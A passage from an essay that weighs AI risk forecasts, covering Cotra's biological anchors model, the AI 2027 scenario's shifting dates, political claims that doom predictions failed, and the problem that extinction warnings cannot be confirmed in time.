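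The sudden and gradual accounts of catastrophe mostly came from different people, so when one weakened and the conclusion stayed, it was mostly not because people had switched reasons, as critics accuse the skeptics of doing. Yudkowsky never gave up the sudden account, and Christiano didn't adopt the gradual one to rescue an earlier belief in the sudden one. Critics also mistake different people's arguments for one person's when they say "the skeptics" keep changing their reasons.

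Anyone who had relied on the idea of a sudden takeoff, though, should have become less worried after losing confidence in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone put the risk at 20 percent, with 15 points from a sudden takeoff and 5 from gradual dangers. If Garfinkel persuaded this person that a sudden takeoff was only a third as likely, the total should fall to about 10 percent. It would stay at 20 only if the gradual dangers now seemed three times as likely as before, and that increase would need its own argument.

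Progress so far has been mostly gradual. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds only two bends in the main trends, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one when reasoning models arrived in 2024. This doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff, which was supposed to begin when AI could do AI research by itself. In *AI 2027*, AI improves gradually along familiar trends until it automates coding, and superintelligence follows within a year.

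### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system using several biological "anchors", including the computation a human brain does and the computation all animal brains did during evolution. She then estimated how fast the computation available to developers would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. Her median date was about 2050.

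The date depends heavily on the growth rate. Roughly,

years to wait = (powers of ten still to go) ÷ log₁₀(growth factor per year)

Alexander describes the gap as about 12 powers of ten. If effective computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Cotra expected, closing the gap takes about 22 years. It actually grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, and at that rate closing the gap takes under 12 years.

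Cotra had been nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the later estimate was about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on one study of an old image-recognition test, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones. She had told readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other and expected many of them to want to change it. With the corrected growth rates, a later version of the model gives 2030.

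Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 percent to 35. Her most important reason was a change of target, from AI that could do most of the work of scientists to AI that could automate AI research, which she thought would quickly lead to the rest. The verdict is "revised with reasons", because Cotra listed this change first and explained it, though a suspicious reader could call it moving the goalposts, since an easier target brings the date forward.

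In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* she also wrote that she was tempted to change her mind too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. She felt pressure in the other direction too, because most of her friends believed powerful AI was coming soon and criticized her only for being too cautious.

A median forecast is easy to misread. After *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) appeared, a reader asked Stein-Perlman to mention in the title that Ajeya gave a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, in case people thought they were safe until 2040.

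People still argue over how much credit Ajeya Cotra deserves for her Bio Anchors report. Alexander thinks her model was good except for one bad number. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, and that this one was wrong. It compares the report to an economic forecast in which the worst case is the Second Coming and the best is the arrival of aliens. The extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. Averaging several estimates helps only if the method that produced them is sound, and the report's use of worms should have been a warning that its method was not.

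Yudkowsky had rejected Cotra's whole method in 2021. He declined to name a year, but said his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He looks closer to the truth, but nobody could have checked his reasoning line by line, which is how others found the faulty number in Cotra's. Strictly, her forecast hasn't failed yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. If it is wrong, it put the date too late, whereas an alarmist would be expected to put it too early.

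### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its authors called 2027 the most likely single year for the events it described, but their median dates were already later. Readers remembered the title, as they had with Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". By late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, gave his estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

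Early in 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, and that most of the other predictions were on track. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculates that, at the slower pace, the main events would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast was then 2029 for full automation of coding, with superintelligence about a year later. His colleague Eli Lifland expected automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after that. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier again.

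A forecaster whose deadline recedes by a year every year can never be wrong, and the group's forecast was starting to follow that pattern in 2025. In 2026 the forecast moved earlier again, which is some evidence against it. The group also published a spreadsheet listing each quantitative prediction and its result, so outsiders can dispute the scoring. The verdict is "revised with reasons". That would be harder to defend if, in 2029, the median forecast were 2032 and the group had not explained what went wrong.

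### The claim that doom predictions had failed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He said that pessimists had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become godlike, but that the leading companies kept overtaking one another and their models were becoming specialized. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

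Sacks had a point about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's older scenarios, which centered on a single project pulling far ahead. Several years of close competition are evidence against that, though he allowed that things could change. But he was wrong to say that doom predictions in general had failed, because hardly anyone had predicted that AI would take off by August 2025. *AI 2027* placed the takeoff in 2027, and in a 2023 interview Yudkowsky said nobody was claiming that the systems then in use were dangerous yet. Since both sides generally expected no takeoff by August 2025, its absence does little to support either.

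Some predictions of doom have failed. In a 2022 post, Garfinkel listed Yudkowsky's early ones. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. He has long since disowned much of what he believed at that age. Garfinkel wanted people who deferred to Yudkowsky to do so less, and readers objected that he had left out Yudkowsky's successful predictions. Both the list and the objection seem fair.

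GPT-5 disappointed many users, but it didn't reassure the best-known pessimists. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), published in The Atlantic two weeks after the release, quotes Soares saying, "We've run out of time." Max Tegmark told Wong that we were "two years away from something we could lose control over", which can be checked in August 2027. His wording is loose enough that people could already argue over whether July's break-in met it.

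Others adjusted their estimates. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, assumed that METR's time horizons would keep doubling every 170 days. At that rate, AI would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in about four years, and its author now thought very short timelines less likely. The next year, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering (SWE) on the same blog, explained where the earlier view had been wrong and expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025.

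Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member interviewed for the collection that Obsolete introduced, worried that people who gave very early dates were setting themselves up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. Sacks's post suggests this had already begun.

### The two sides compared

| | Skeptics | Those who warn |
|---|---|---|
| Said what would change their minds | Etzioni published four signs and Ng one. Most gave none | Almost nobody outside the 2023 study |
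| Made precise forecasts | Brooks and Marcus published dated lists. LeCun's cat has no date | Cotra and the AI Futures Project gave dates and probabilities. Yudkowsky mostly didn't |
| Revised openly | Narayanan and Kapoor did, as did the Winograd schemas' designers. Etzioni hasn't mentioned his signs | Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Redwood Research did. Yudkowsky mostly denies any error about values |

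Neither side has a good record on conditions that would change its mind, though Etzioni did more than most of his critics. The worried side does better on dates and probabilities, partly because many of its members forecast as a hobby or a job. But they have revised their estimates of when AI will arrive much more readily than their estimates of how dangerous it will be. The updates from Cotra, the AI Futures Project and Redwood Research were all about arrival. Skeptics have similarly conceded that AI became capable sooner than they expected, but kept their view of the danger.

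Some people who warn of catastrophe also make vague claims. Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state this prediction precisely enough to test, and gives that version about a 6 percent chance of coming true. It still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, which seems right. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, Anthropic should say so as plainly as it made the prediction.

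### Warnings that nobody can confirm in time

Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance when they bet on the end of the world, because Yudkowsky couldn't have collected afterwards. Similarly, people who warn of extinction can't be fully vindicated, because nobody would be left to see that they were right. If they are wrong, it may take decades to find out, which makes their warnings harder to refute than a claim about driverless cars.

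Survival is evidence against a warning of extinction, but how strong it is depends on the warning. Suppose you think a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50 percent and a skeptic who puts it at 0.1 percent are equally likely to be right. People would survive in 500 of 1,000 worlds where the pessimist is right and in 999 of 1,000 where the skeptic is. If you are alive in 2031, the chance that the pessimist was right has therefore fallen from 50 percent to about 33. If the pessimist had said 10 percent, it would have fallen only to about 47. Most worried people give figures closer to 10 percent than to 50 and spread them over many decades, so a few years without catastrophe are only weak evidence against their view.

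A warning that helps prevent a catastrophe can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, and afterwards many people concluded that it had never been serious. If governments restrict AI and nothing terrible happens, the two sides will disagree about why.

A subtler bias affects which dangers people go on fearing. When researchers can study a risk closely, as they can with climate change, they often rule out the worst outcomes and become calmer, but they stay worried about risks they can't study this way. So the risks that people consider most likely to end humanity will tend to be the ones that are hardest to study. This doesn't show that the fear of AI is mistaken, but worried people shouldn't treat the lack of a refutation as support.

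The skeptics can't be proved right in time either, since a claim that AI won't cause extinction this century can't be confirmed until 2100, though it could be proved wrong at any moment before then. Both sides can instead predict earlier events that the other side thinks unlikely. A writer at Redwood Research asked for such predictions from Anthropic, whose forecast of powerful AI included no intermediate predictions that people could check first.
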